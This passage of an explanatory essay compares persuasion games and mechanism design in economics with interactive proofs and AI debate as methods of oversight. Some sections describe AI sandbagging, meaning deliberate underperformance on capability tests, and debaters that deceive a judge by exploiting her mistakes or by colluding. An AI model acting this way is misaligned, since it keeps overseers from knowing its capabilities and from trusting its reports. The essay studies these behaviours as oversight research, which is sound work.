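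Real certificates are often like this. Suppose the garage emails its result to the seller with a 512-bit digital signature. Even if the battery is poor, some 512-bit string is a valid signature for "excellent", and a seller with unlimited time could find it by trying every string. So M(poor) contains the "excellent" certificate for a seller with unlimited computing power but not for an ordinary one. The available evidence therefore depends partly on the advocate, though economists treat it as a fact about the state. If the advocate is much more capable than the garage expected, the evidence may become cheap talk.

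### When a good rule makes people exaggerate

An NP verifier follows a rule fixed in advance. Economists more often ask which rule the judge should choose, assuming she can announce one and keep to it. They call such a rule a mechanism, and they call a person's private information the person's type.

If anyone can report any type, the revelation principle simplifies the search for a rule. Whatever the judge can achieve with some rule, she can also achieve with one under which everybody tells the truth. Under the new rule, she asks each person for their type, works out what that type would have said under the old rule, and responds as the old rule prescribed. People gain nothing by lying, because the judge already applies the strategy they would have used.

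Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, asked when this still holds if the reports available to a person depend on their true type, which economists call partial verification. The answer is the nested range condition, which requires that if type A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) describes the condition as necessary and sufficient. Arrival times satisfy it because people can pretend to have come later than they did, but not earlier. Someone who came at nine can pretend to have come at ten or eleven, and someone who came at ten can pretend to have come at eleven.

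Small exaggerations break the condition. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) gives an abstract example that fits the used car. Suppose a careful charge before the test can make a poor battery pass as fair and a fair one as excellent, but cannot make a poor one pass as excellent. The price is £6,000, so the buyer wants the excellent cars (worth £10,000) and the fair ones (worth £7,000) but not the poor ones (worth £4,000).

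If the buyer accepts every car that tests as fair or better, owners of poor batteries will cheat and sell her their cars. If she accepts only cars that test as excellent, owners of fair batteries will cheat to reach that result, but owners of poor ones can't cheat enough to reach it. The stricter rule gets her exactly the cars she wants, with an average gain of £1,667 per car offered, but it works only because owners of fair batteries misreport.

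No truthful rule does as well. To keep owners honest, she must treat those with fair batteries at least as well as those with excellent ones, and those with poor batteries at least as well as those with fair ones. Her best truthful rule is therefore to buy everything, for an average gain of £1,000. Zhang and colleagues also prove that finding the best rule is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, even with only two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way.

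Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that the nested range condition may be too restrictive. Much of the trouble comes from using one message as both a statement and evidence. If the seller can say "fair" and separately hand over a test result of "excellent", the buyer can accept any seller with that result, and no seller has to make a false statement. An NP proof already separates the claim ("this formula is satisfiable") from the string that supports it.

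Separating them also suggests a more natural definition of imitation, in which formula x can imitate formula x′ if every message available for x′ is also available for x. This relation always satisfies the nested range condition, because a set that contains a second set also contains every subset of the second. A satisfiable formula can imitate an unsatisfiable one if its witnesses are withheld, but an unsatisfiable formula can't imitate a satisfiable one. In the table of formulas, F1 and F2 can therefore each imitate F3, but F3 can't imitate either of them.

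### AI capabilities as hard evidence

Bergemann and colleagues build their theory of AI oversight on this kind of one-sided imitation. A type in their model specifies the actions the AI can carry out, its preferences, its beliefs, and how informative a signal it will receive about the world. They define a verification order in which one type ranks at least as high as another if it can pass every test the other can. In their main illustration, this means that it can take every action the other can and has information at least as good. An AI can then claim to be any type that ranks no higher than its own.

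They call this order a kind of hard evidence and assume that it is transitive, which is the nested range condition again.

Bergemann and colleagues use the assumption to prove a revelation principle for an AI that acts as well as reports. Any outcome the designer can reach with one round of communication is also reachable with a rule under which the AI is both honest and obedient. After the AI reports its type, the rule recommends a plan of action and sets the rewards. The AI then receives its private signal and chooses what to do. The designer therefore has to deter the AI from lying and then disobeying, such as pretending to be weak and later doing something that only a strong system could do.

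The proof depends on who can imitate whom. Suppose a strong AI gains by posing as a weak one under the new rule. Under the old rule, the strong AI could also have said anything the weak one could, so it could have made the same gain. But then its behavior under the old rule wasn't an equilibrium.

Bergemann and colleagues apply this to sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. In their example, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that only the AI knows. A system of capability c can't take an action above c, and it prefers to overshoot the right action by a bias b. The designer can cap the action, as one might cap an agent's spending. If she knew c and b, the best cap would be the lower of c and 1 − b.

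Hard evidence of ability is useful only if able systems gain by showing it. Suppose bias rises with capability, with b = 0.4c − 0.1. A system with c = 0.75 has a bias of 0.2 and should get a cap of 0.75. A system with c = 1 has a bias of 0.3 and should get a cap of 0.7, so it does better by failing the harder tests and taking the weaker system's cap. Whenever bias rises with capability, the designer does just as well by skipping the tests and setting one cap for everyone. If bias falls with capability, stronger systems should get looser caps, so no system gains by looking weaker, and the designer does as well as if she knew everything.

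The premise that nobody can counterfeit a capability may not always hold. Suppose an evaluator multiplies two large primes and asks an AI to factor the product. A correct answer is a witness in the complexity theorist's sense, since the evaluator can confirm it by multiplication, wherever it came from. But it shows that the AI can factor large numbers only if the AI hadn't already seen the answer. An AI also may not always be able to hide an ability. Bergemann and colleagues mention a technique that adds a little noise to a model to bring out abilities it is hiding, which could rule out some of the imitation that their order allows.

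Claims about what an AI wants have no similar protection. In a second example, Bergemann and colleagues assume that all systems are equally capable and differ only in bias, and that each can claim any bias. An AI's report about its own alignment is then cheap talk, and the designer learns from it only if the rewards and permissions make honesty worthwhile.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the approach to an AI whose type changes over time. It distinguishes verification, which limits the claims an AI can substantiate, from monitoring, which produces evidence about what the AI is or does. A single evaluation may serve either purpose. In a disclosure game, the judge sees only what the advocate chooses to show, so monitoring gives her evidence that the advocate doesn't select.

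## When does a second advocate help the judge?

A judge who sees only what one advocate chooses to show her can still learn everything if she knows enough about him.

### One seller and a skeptical buyer

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of hard evidence about his product and may be as vague as he likes. In equilibrium, a buyer who can tell that something is missing assumes that the salesman withholds information only when it is very unfavorable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

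For the used car, this means that the buyer pays for the worst battery that fits what the seller has proved:

| What the seller proves | Who can prove it | What the buyer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Every seller | £4,000 |
| "Fair or better" | Owners of fair and excellent batteries | £7,000 |
| "Excellent" | Owners of excellent batteries | £10,000 |

Vagueness never raises the price, so unraveling occurs as before, and a second advocate would have nothing to add. But the buyer can only apply this rule if she meets several conditions:

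- **She knows what the seller wants.** A car's owner wants a high valuation for an insurance claim and a low one for tax. A valuer who doesn't know the purpose can't tell which facts a silent owner is hiding.
- **She knows what the seller could have shown.** If many sellers never had the battery tested, silence is weaker evidence of a poor one.
- **She knows which facts matter.** A buyer who has never heard of battery wear won't notice that the certificate is missing.
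- **She draws the right conclusion from silence.** Economists call people who draw too little from it "cursed".

### Two opponents and a trusting arbitrator

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that competition between advocates can make up for what the judge doesn't know if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed.

Suppose two business partners are splitting up. One will keep the company car and buy out the other's share at a valuation that an arbitrator sets. Both partners have a copy of the battery certificate. The arbitrator is naive. He values the car at the average over the conditions that the evidence leaves open, and he infers nothing from a partner's silence.

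With no evidence, the arbitrator would value the car at £7,000. If the battery is excellent, the departing partner shows the certificate and the valuation rises to £10,000. If it is poor, the partner keeping the car shows it and the valuation falls to £4,000. If it is fair, neither partner gains by showing it, and the £7,000 valuation is correct even though the arbitrator hasn't learned the battery's condition.

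The arbitrator's starting figure doesn't matter either. If he knew nothing about cars and began at £9,000, the partner keeping the car would correct him whenever the battery was fair or poor. One partner has a reason to prove the truth when the valuation is too high, and the other does when it is too low, so one of them will correct any wrong valuation. The arbitrator only has to understand a certificate when he sees one. He needn't know which partner wants what, how common poor batteries are, or what to infer from silence.

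For this result, the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica require that, in every state, some sender wants that state to be known. That sender must also be able to prove it, which is a substantial assumption.

Opposed advocates also remove an ambiguity in yes-or-no decisions. When the price of the car was fixed at £6,000, in one equilibrium the buyer bought without seeing a certificate. If a rival who wants her to walk away also has the certificate, he will show it whenever the battery is poor.

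Milgrom and Roberts add a case in which the advocates needn't be direct opponents, because the judge is trying to advance the advocates' welfare. Suppose a council wants to put a bus stop where the residents of two villages will walk the least in total. Any other site means more total walking, so at least one village would be worse off there than at the best site. That village has a reason to produce the evidence.

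Competition doesn't help a naive judge if the advocates all benefit from the same mistake. Two contractors bidding to replace a bridge may compete on price, but neither will volunteer a survey showing that the old bridge is sound. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that some settings need both competing advocates and a skeptical judge. In *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2016) also found that competition between firms doesn't always protect consumers from exploitation. Laws that force firms to disclose quality can even make consumers worse off.

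### One prover and a referee with coins

In complexity theory, the value of a second advocate depends first on whether the referee can toss coins. A referee without coins that hears one prover can decide only the problems in NP, however long the two talk. The prover can predict every question, so it could write out the whole conversation beforehand as a witness. With a second, opposing prover, the referee can decide any problem in PSPACE.

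If the referee can toss coins, one prover is enough for PSPACE. Carsten Lund and colleagues and Adi Shamir proved this around 1990. Their result is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. Christos Papadimitriou had already shown that random moves could replace the no-prover, but in his games the yes-prover's chance of winning might be exactly one-half when the answer is "yes" and only slightly less when it is "no". Feigenbaum explains that the later theorem achieves the same power with a gap between two-thirds and one-third, which a referee can detect by repeating the game.

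The unsatisfiable formula F3, which is (a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b), illustrates part of the method. The prover and the referee first arithmetize it. They write 1 for true and 0 for false, replace "not a" with 1 − a, replace "a or b" with a + b − ab, and multiply the clauses together:

P(a, b) = (a + b − ab)(1 − a + ab)(1 − b)

P is 1 for an assignment that satisfies F3 and 0 for one that doesn't, so F3 is unsatisfiable exactly when the four values of P add up to 0. The prover shows this as follows:

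1. It adds P(a, 0) to P(a, 1) and sends the result, a − a². The referee checks that the values of this expression at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 0.
2. The referee picks a random number for a, say 5, at which the expression equals −20. The prover now has to show that P(5, 0) and P(5, 1) add up to −20. It sends P(5, b), which is (5 − 4b)(5b − 4)(1 − b), and the referee checks the sum.
3. The referee picks a random number for b, say 3, at which the new expression equals 154. It then works out P(5, 3) from the formula, also gets 154, and accepts.

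Now suppose a prover falsely claims that F2, which has two satisfying assignments, is unsatisfiable. The correct expression in the first step is just 1, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 2. The check requires a sum of 0, so the prover must send a different expression. Two different expressions of degree at most 2 agree on at most two numbers, so if the referee picks at random from a billion numbers, the probability that they agree on the one it picks is at most two in a billion. If they disagree, the prover has a new false claim to defend, and in the last step the referee evaluates the formula itself.

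With 100 variables, this takes 100 rounds, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. The proof for all of PSPACE uses the same idea, with extra steps that keep the degrees low.

In a public argument about a fully specified computation, a second prover therefore doesn't enlarge the class of problems that the referee can decide. But the theorem doesn't limit the prover's work, which researchers are still trying to reduce. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for PSPACE problems that take up to about n^(log n) steps to solve. The prover needs only polynomially more time than the computation, and the verifier still runs in time polynomial in n. Many PSPACE problems seem to need exponential time, which is beyond that limit.

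### Steps that depend on a person's judgment

In the last check on F3, the referee evaluated the formula at a = 5 and b = 3, which it could do because it had the formula. But suppose a and b record whether a contract includes each of two optional clauses, and part of the formula is H(a, b), which is 1 if a lawyer considers the resulting contract fair. The lawyer can judge a contract that includes the first clause and omits the second, but no contract corresponds to a = 5 and b = 3. The prover can therefore make up a value for H(5, 3), and the referee has nothing to compare it with.

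A cleverer method wouldn't solve the problem in general. Suppose an oracle gives random yes-or-no answers to 1,000 questions, and the referee must decide whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. A dishonest prover can pick one question at random and act exactly as an honest prover would if that answer were reversed. An honest prover would convince the referee in that case, so the dishonest one will too, unless the referee asks the oracle that question. A referee that asks 10 of the 1,000 questions has a 1% chance of including the one the prover picked.

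With 2¹⁰⁰ questions, the referee has almost no chance. Yet the problem needs very little memory, because an algorithm can ask the questions one at a time and remember only whether the count so far is odd. Relative to this oracle, one prover is therefore not enough to decide every problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit two 1994 papers, one of them by Lance Fortnow, with the discovery that IP = PSPACE fails relative to some oracles.

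Two opposed provers can still settle the dispute by repeated halving, as they did with a long computation. In each round, the yes-prover states whether the count is odd in each half of the list. After 100 rounds, the provers disagree about a single question on the list, and the referee asks the oracle that question.

A theorem relativizes if it holds no matter which oracle the parties share. The theorem that public debate decides exactly PSPACE relativizes, but IP = PSPACE doesn't. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes UK AISI's alignment team as saying that an interactive-proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because an overseer can ask people for their judgment but can't write it out as a formula.

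*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of an AI reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The AI must leave out any study with clear methodological flaws, and only a person can say what counts as such a flaw. In the proposed debate, one AI writes out every step of the review, including its prediction of each human judgment. The other AI points to one step it considers wrong. The judge checks that step and needs to ask a person at most one question, even if the review covers 400 studies.

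### Doing without the second prover

*How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate requires two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. In the counting example, the no-prover is useless if it can't identify the wrong half or won't report it. To avoid this requirement, the paper proves that a single prover is enough, even with an oracle, under either of two conditions.

The first condition is that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The simplest protocol works like this:

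1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the referee a short digital fingerprint of the list, so that it can't feasibly alter the list later.
2. It proves, by a cryptographic method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, that the listed answers lead to the claimed result.
3. The referee chooses entries at random, makes the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle.

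If ε is 10%, the referee checks 20 entries. A list with more than 10% of its answers wrong would pass with probability about 12%, or 0.2% if the referee checked 60. A list with fewer errors may well pass, but robustness ensures that the result is still correct. The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the list.

The fingerprint binds only provers with limited computing power. Another version is sound against any prover, but it needs more oracle queries when some questions depend on the answers to others.

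The paper argues that robustness is a natural condition for human judgment, since people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn wouldn't mean much. It suggests asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. However, its opening example is a legal contract in which every passage must be correct, and repetition doesn't make that verdict robust enough to be useful. Suppose 25 people judge each of 1,000 clauses. Changing 13 of the 25,000 answers can reverse the verdict on one clause, and therefore on the contract. So ε is less than 0.05%, and the referee needs more than 4,000 checks, while asking one person about every clause would take only 1,000.

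This weakness matters because a dishonest drafter may need only a few words. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power through a few phrases in laws he drafted. Random checks would probably miss such phrases, but an equally skilled opponent would look for them.

The second condition is that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. The prover encodes all its questions as one polynomial, G, and all the answers as another, F, and commits to both. The referee picks a random point u and checks that F(u) matches the oracle's answer to G(u). A single false answer makes F differ from the correct polynomial at almost every point. One query therefore almost certainly exposes the false answer, so the computation doesn't need to be robust.

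A lawyer's judgment doesn't meet this condition, because the oracle must answer at points like a = 5. A database can meet it after a standard conversion. For example, a database with two entries, 1 and 0, becomes the line 1 − z, which equals −4 at z = 5. Computing such a value generally requires every entry in the database, however large it is. The single query therefore takes little work only if someone the referee trusts has already done the conversion.

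### What the second advocate replaces

In both theories, the second advocate makes up for something the judge doesn't know, but what the judge doesn't know differs between the two. This parallel is an analogy between separate theorems.

| | Persuasion game | Public refereed game |
|---|---|---|
| What lets the judge manage with one advocate | Knowing the advocate's aims and what he could have shown | Having the whole computation written out |
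| How the judge uses it | She assumes the worst about anything he withholds | It tests the prover's claims at random points |
| When the judge needs a second advocate | She doesn't know his aims, or draws no conclusion from silence | Steps depend on a black box, and a few answers can change the result |
| What the second advocate provides | The fact that the first left out | The location of the false step |

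The two theories make different assumptions about motives. The skeptical buyer's rule works only if she is right about what the seller wants. IP = PSPACE requires no assumption about what the prover wants, because the referee's random tests catch a false claim whatever the prover's motive. When an oracle forces the referee to rely on a second prover, the referee loses this advantage, because the no-prover must now want to expose the error. Unlike the buyer, the arbitrator doesn't need to know which partner wants a high valuation, but he does need the partners to want opposite outcomes. If they had secretly agreed to share the tax saved by a low valuation, neither would show him an "excellent" certificate. Similarly, two provers that both wanted the referee to rule "odd" could deceive it just as easily.

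## Must every false claim have a refutation that someone can show?

The arbitrator who valued the company car could safely be naive because each partner held a certificate that settled the question. Advocates can often show much less. They may hold documents that rule out only one possibility, or have time to present only one document out of many. Economists have worked out how little evidence the judge needs to reach the right answer.

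### One message that proves everything

Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, call evidence normal if, in every state, each advocate has one message that proves as much as all his messages together. In symbols, M(s) must contain a message m* such that, if m* is also available in another state s′, then so is everything else in M(s). Economists also call this the full reports condition. It holds whenever advocates can present any combination of their documents.

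A shortage of time can keep evidence from being normal. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, a person may be able to play classical music, blues, both or neither. Someone who plays both can prove either skill with one piece but needs two pieces to prove both, so the evidence isn't normal if there is only time for one.

Normal evidence may prove very little. If the only question is whether someone can play the piano at all, the evidence is normal, but nobody can refute a false claim that the person can play.

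Normality simplifies the hearing. Bull and Watson prove that with normality, the judge loses nothing by collecting all statements and evidence at the same time. Without it, she may need more than one stage, but three are enough. The advocates first send her private messages, she replies privately, and then they show their evidence.

A judge in an AI debate can't assume normality, because a debater may know a whole thousand-page contract but be able to quote only a few lines of it in a short debate.

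### Believing a claim until someone refutes it

Refutability requires that, for every true state s and every other state s′, some advocate has a message available in s but not in s′. Showing that message proves that the state isn't s′, though it may not reveal what the state is.

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, asked when a judge who knows very little about the advocates' preferences or strategies can still learn the truth. They found that she needs surprisingly little proof if she knows that the advocates want different outcomes. Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate this with two lawyers arguing over damages. Here is a version with three possible amounts, in which only the defendant's lawyer has evidence:

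| True damages | What the defendant's lawyer can prove |
|---|---|
| £10,000 | "Not £20,000" or "not £30,000" |
| £20,000 | "Not £10,000" or "not £30,000" |
| £30,000 | "Not £10,000" or "not £20,000" |

She may show only one document. The evidence therefore isn't normal, since it takes two documents to prove the amount, but there is a document against every false claim. The hearing has three steps:

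1. The plaintiff's lawyer claims an amount.
2. The defendant's lawyer shows one document and claims an amount of her own.
3. The judge accepts the plaintiff's figure unless the document refutes it, in which case he accepts the defendant's.

Suppose the true figure is £20,000. If the plaintiff's lawyer claims £30,000, her opponent proves that the figure is not £30,000 and claims £10,000, which the judge awards. If she claims £20,000, her opponent can't refute it and the judge awards £20,000, so she does best by telling the truth.

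The judge would have been wrong to award £10,000. His rule works because the prospect of that award deters the plaintiff's lawyer from exaggerating, so the judge never has to make it. He doesn't need to know which lawyer wants a high figure, or even which figures are possible. But the lawyers have to disagree, because if both wanted a high award, the defendant's lawyer would let the £30,000 claim stand.

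Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, notes that the judge can't achieve this if the lawyers speak at the same time. If the true figure is £10,000, the plaintiff's lawyer could claim either £20,000 or £30,000, and an opponent who hasn't heard the claim can rule out only one of them.

Speaking in turn helps the judge because the plaintiff's lawyer must commit to a figure before seeing the evidence against it. Separate questioning made the seller in the toll-receipt case commit in the same way.

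Irving and colleagues found the same effect in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. An honest player and a liar took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a program acting as judge. The honest player won about 74% of the games when the liar could leave its answer open, and about 89% when the liar had to name a digit at the start.

### When the evidence is in the wrong hands

*Direct Implementation with Evidence* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2021) describes a government that must decide whether to allow a construction project, shrink it or scrap it. The right choice depends on whether the threat to the environment is low, medium or high. A construction firm and an environmental organization both know the threat level. The firm always wants the project to go ahead in full, and the organization always wants it scrapped.

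| True threat | What the firm can prove | What the organization can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing | Nothing |
| Medium | "Not low" | Nothing |
| High | "Not low" or "high" | "High" |

Suppose the threat is medium, but the organization says it is high and nobody can refute this. The government can still reject the claim, because the organization could have proved it if it were true. The judge in an NP proof likewise rejects "this formula is satisfiable" when she is given no witness. So a false claim doesn't need a refutation if the judge can demand a proof that would exist if the claim were true.

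The firm's claim that the threat is low is harder to deal with. Only the firm can refute it, and the firm doesn't want to. The organization will say "not low" whether or not the threat is low. A better-designed hearing can't help, because the firm can do everything under a medium threat that it can do under a low one, and the organization's options are the same in both cases. So any tactic that wins the firm full permission when the threat is low also works when the threat is medium.

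Fines can solve this problem. Banerjee and colleagues prove that if the government can impose fines larger than anyone's stake in the decision, then in equilibrium it always makes the right decision and nobody pays a fine. This requires only a very weak condition, called measurability, which is that whenever two states call for different decisions, at least one party has different evidence available in them. The firm's "not low" document satisfies this condition for low and medium threats. The theorem also assumes that the evidence is normal, that all the parties know the true state, and that the government can commit to its rules. So false claims don't always have to be refutable, but when they aren't, the judge needs either a claimant who could prove a true claim or the power to punish.

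### Following a false claim down a tree

In AI debate, the judge relies on the opposing debater to provide the refutation. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, two systems debate where a person should go on vacation, with Alice suggesting Alaska and Bob suggesting Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The full case for either place is a huge tree of points and replies, but the debate follows a single path through it, and Alice would have lost if she had switched to Hawaii halfway through.

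An argument tree can also be made of sub-claims. Alice splits her claim into parts, and splits those parts again, until each is simple enough for the judge to check. These simplest claims are the leaves. The sub-claims in each split must together imply the claim above them, so a false claim always has at least one false sub-claim.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which Alice counts prime numbers by repeatedly splitting the range in half. In a small version where she splits it into thirds instead, Alice claims that there are 25 primes from 1 to 90, but there are 24.

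1. Alice says that there are 10 primes from 1 to 30, 8 from 31 to 60 and 7 from 61 to 90. The judge confirms that these add up to 25. Bob challenges the second figure, which should be 7.
2. Alice says that there are 2 primes from 31 to 40, 4 from 41 to 50 and 2 from 51 to 60. The judge confirms that these add up to 8. Bob again challenges the second figure.
3. The judge tests the ten numbers from 41 to 50, finds three primes (41, 43 and 47) and rules for Bob.

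The whole tree has nine leaves, and the judge checked one. If she had picked it at random, she would have had a one-in-nine chance of finding the error. Alice had to put the extra prime in some range, and Bob could have followed it to whichever one she chose. A tree with 20 levels of splitting would have about 3.5 billion leaves, but the debate would need only 20 challenges and the judge would still check one leaf.

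If Alice had claimed 24 and given the correct figure for each range, Bob would have had nothing to expose. But if she had defended 24 with figures of 11, 6 and 7, she would have lost, even though they add up to 24. A false leaf shows only that her defense contains an error, and her original claim may still be true. The judge's rule in the damages case has the same limitation. Both rules give the first speaker a reason to be truthful, but neither ensures a correct verdict if she makes a mistake.

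### Does the tree satisfy refutability?

One can translate the prime-counting debate into a persuasion game. The translation follows from the definitions of the two models and is not a published theorem.

| Persuasion game | Argument tree |
|---|---|
| The state | Which claims in the tree are true and which are false |
| A piece of evidence | A leaf that the judge can check |
| Refutability: some evidence rules out each false state | Decomposition: each false claim has a false sub-claim |
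| An opponent who wants to refute the claim | The other debater |

The match is closest if Alice gives the figures for all nine leaves at the start. Bob then picks one leaf for the judge to check, and the judge believes Alice unless that leaf is wrong. This game has the same form as the damages hearing, with one claim and one piece of evidence, and it needs no tree. The tree is needed when there are 3.5 billion leaves, because Alice can't write out all the figures and the judge can't read them. Economists don't usually limit the length of a claim, so a lawyer in their models can describe even the most complicated state in one message.

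Without Alice's list, no single leaf refutes her claim. The judge finds three primes from 41 to 50, but as far as she can tell, the total could still be 25, because the other eight ranges might contain 22. In general, evidence refutes a claim only if no state is consistent with both. Many lists of nine figures add up to 25, and some have a 3 for the range from 41 to 50. Alice's answers narrow these down to lists with a 4 there, and the judge's check then refutes her.

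Those answers are cheap talk, since Alice could have given any numbers that add up. They help the judge only because they commit Alice to a figure that the judge can check. The plaintiff's claim in the damages case is also cheap talk, but the documents that could refute it already exist, so one claim is enough. In a debate, the number of claims grows with the depth of the tree. Bull and Watson's theorem that three stages are always enough doesn't remove the need for these claims, because it doesn't limit how much an advocate can say in one stage.

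The tree's advantage over the government's hearing is that Bob doesn't need to own a document, because the judge tests the leaf herself and either debater can direct her to it. But he does need to know which sub-claim is false, and in some arguments finding it may be infeasible.

The translation also has the problem of logical omniscience. Only one list of nine figures is arithmetically possible, so the judge in a standard economic model would already know it. If the leaves were nine invoices that she hadn't seen, she would be uncertain about the state, and the damages model would apply directly.

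### Arguments that don't split cleanly

Amplification, a related proposal for supervising AI, relies on a person to split a question into sub-questions. In a debate, a debater can propose the split, and the judge only has to decide whether it is valid. Irving and colleagues see this as an advantage because good splits may be too hard for people to find. But the main claim can be false even when every sub-claim is true.

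Suppose a project will finish on time only if 20 independent tasks do, and each has a 95% chance. Alice claims that the project will probably finish on time and supports this with 20 sub-claims, one for each task, that it will probably finish on time. The chance that every task finishes on time is only about 36%, so her main claim is false. But all 20 sub-claims are true, so to win, Bob has to attack the way Alice split the claim, and the judge has to understand why the split is invalid.

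Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. Alice would then have to state a probability for the whole project, and the judge could multiply the 20 probabilities. This works when the judge knows how to combine the evidence, but Irving and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate gives the right answer when different lines of evidence can't be combined by a simple operation such as addition.

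Irving and colleagues found a similar problem with simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater can choose the outcomes of random events so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. For example, it could report that a coin came up heads 100 times in a row, and the opponent would have no single false step to point to. They left open how to design a natural debate for such cases.

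A judge may also have to assess a step that she only partly understands. In one example from Irving and colleagues, the debaters agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still conclude that the free functor is unique. Irving and colleagues ask whether people are good at this, and whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but isn't.

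### A judge who gets a leaf wrong

The proof that debate works assumes that the judge never makes a mistake on the final check. Suppose that the judge of the prime-counting debate thinks 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). Alice can claim 25 primes in total, when there are 24, and put the extra one between 51 and 60. When Bob challenges that figure, the judge counts 51, 53 and 59, and rules for Alice. The same mistake can make Alice lose when she honestly claims 24, because Bob can steer the debate to that range, where the judge will reject her correct figure of 2.

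In a persuasion game, this would amount to a forged certificate, because the judge accepts as proof something that a debater can show even when the claim is false. It is more dangerous than a random error because the debaters choose which leaf she checks. She will almost certainly misjudge some leaves in a tree with billions of them, and a debater that knows her weaknesses can look for a misjudged leaf that helps its case.

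Irving and colleagues are particularly concerned about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They suggest using several judges and taking a majority vote, giving more weight to better judges, or training people to judge debates. A vote helps if judges make different mistakes, but not if most of them make the same one, such as thinking that 51 is prime.

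## How much of the case must the judge check?

The judge in the prime-counting debate checked one leaf out of nine and still reached the right verdict. Economists and complexity theorists have both asked how much a judge needs to check, and their answers seem to conflict. In an economic model from 2001, a judge who sees two of five pieces of evidence is bound to make some mistakes. In complexity theory, a referee can read a few bits of a very long debate and almost always pick the right winner.

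### Two reports out of five

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a choice that depends on five facts of equal weight, where the right option is the one that most of the facts support. Suppose a used car comes with five inspection reports, on the battery, brakes, tyres, steering and lights. Each is independently good or bad with equal probability, so there are 32 equally likely states. The buyer wants the car if at least three reports are good. The seller wants her to buy it, a rival dealer wants her not to, and both have read all five reports.

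The seller can show only good reports, and the dealer can show only bad ones. Neither can forge a report or say anything else. The buyer has time to look at two reports in total. She announces in advance who will speak and what will persuade her, and she wants to make the wrong decision in as few states as possible.

If she had time for three reports, she could ask the seller for three good ones and never be wrong. Glazer and Rubinstein defend the limit in a later note, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, by pointing out that evidence can be burdensome to present. A party to a court case has to bring witnesses, for example, and other arguments use up the listener's time or attention.

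Suppose first that only the seller speaks, and he shows two reports. If any two good reports persuade the buyer, she wrongly buys in all ten states where exactly two are good. She does better if she buys only when he shows two good reports from the same group, where one group is battery, brakes and tyres and the other is steering and lights. Whenever three reports are good, at least two of them belong to the same group, so she never turns down a car she should buy. She still buys wrongly in four states, and no rule for a single speaker does better.

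If the seller and the dealer each show one report at the same time, the best rule makes five errors on average. (There are ten states in which each side wins half the time.) But if the dealer replies after seeing the seller's report, the buyer can reduce the errors to three. This is one of the best rules:

| The seller shows a good report on the | The dealer wins only by showing a bad report on the |
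|---|---|
| Battery | Brakes |
| Brakes | Tyres or lights |
| Tyres | Steering |
| Steering | Brakes or lights |
| Lights | Battery or steering |

The seller wins if he has a good report that the dealer can't answer. The buyer wrongly buys when only the battery and brakes are good, or only the tyres and steering. She wrongly refuses when only the battery, tyres and lights are good.

No rule for this kind of debate makes fewer than three errors. Each report the seller might open with forms a set with the replies that would defeat it, and he wins with that opening only if every report in the set is good. He has five possible openings, so there are at most five such sets, but there are ten ways for exactly three reports to be good, and he should win in all of them.

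A set of three reports covers only one of those ten cases. A set of two covers three of them, but it also lets him win when only those two reports are good, which is an error. With two sets of two and three sets of three, he wins in at most nine of the ten cases, so there are at least three errors: one missed case and two wrong purchases. Fewer sets of two would leave more cases uncovered, and more of them would add wrong purchases. A single set of one would cause five errors.

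### Why the force of a reply depends on what it answers

Under this rule, a bad report on the tyres doesn't defeat a good one on the battery, and a bad report on the battery doesn't defeat a good one on the tyres. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair like this, although all the reports matter equally and one might expect that if one reply fails, the reverse would succeed.

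This is because the buyer also learns from what the dealer chose not to show. If the seller shows a good battery report, the dealer would win by showing bad brakes, so if he shows bad tyres instead, the buyer can infer that the brakes are good. With two good reports and one bad one, the car is worth buying unless the steering and lights are both bad, so there is a 75% chance that she should buy. If the dealer does show bad brakes, the chance is only 20%, given how a seller who plays well would have opened. In both cases, she has no reason to regret her rule after hearing the debate.

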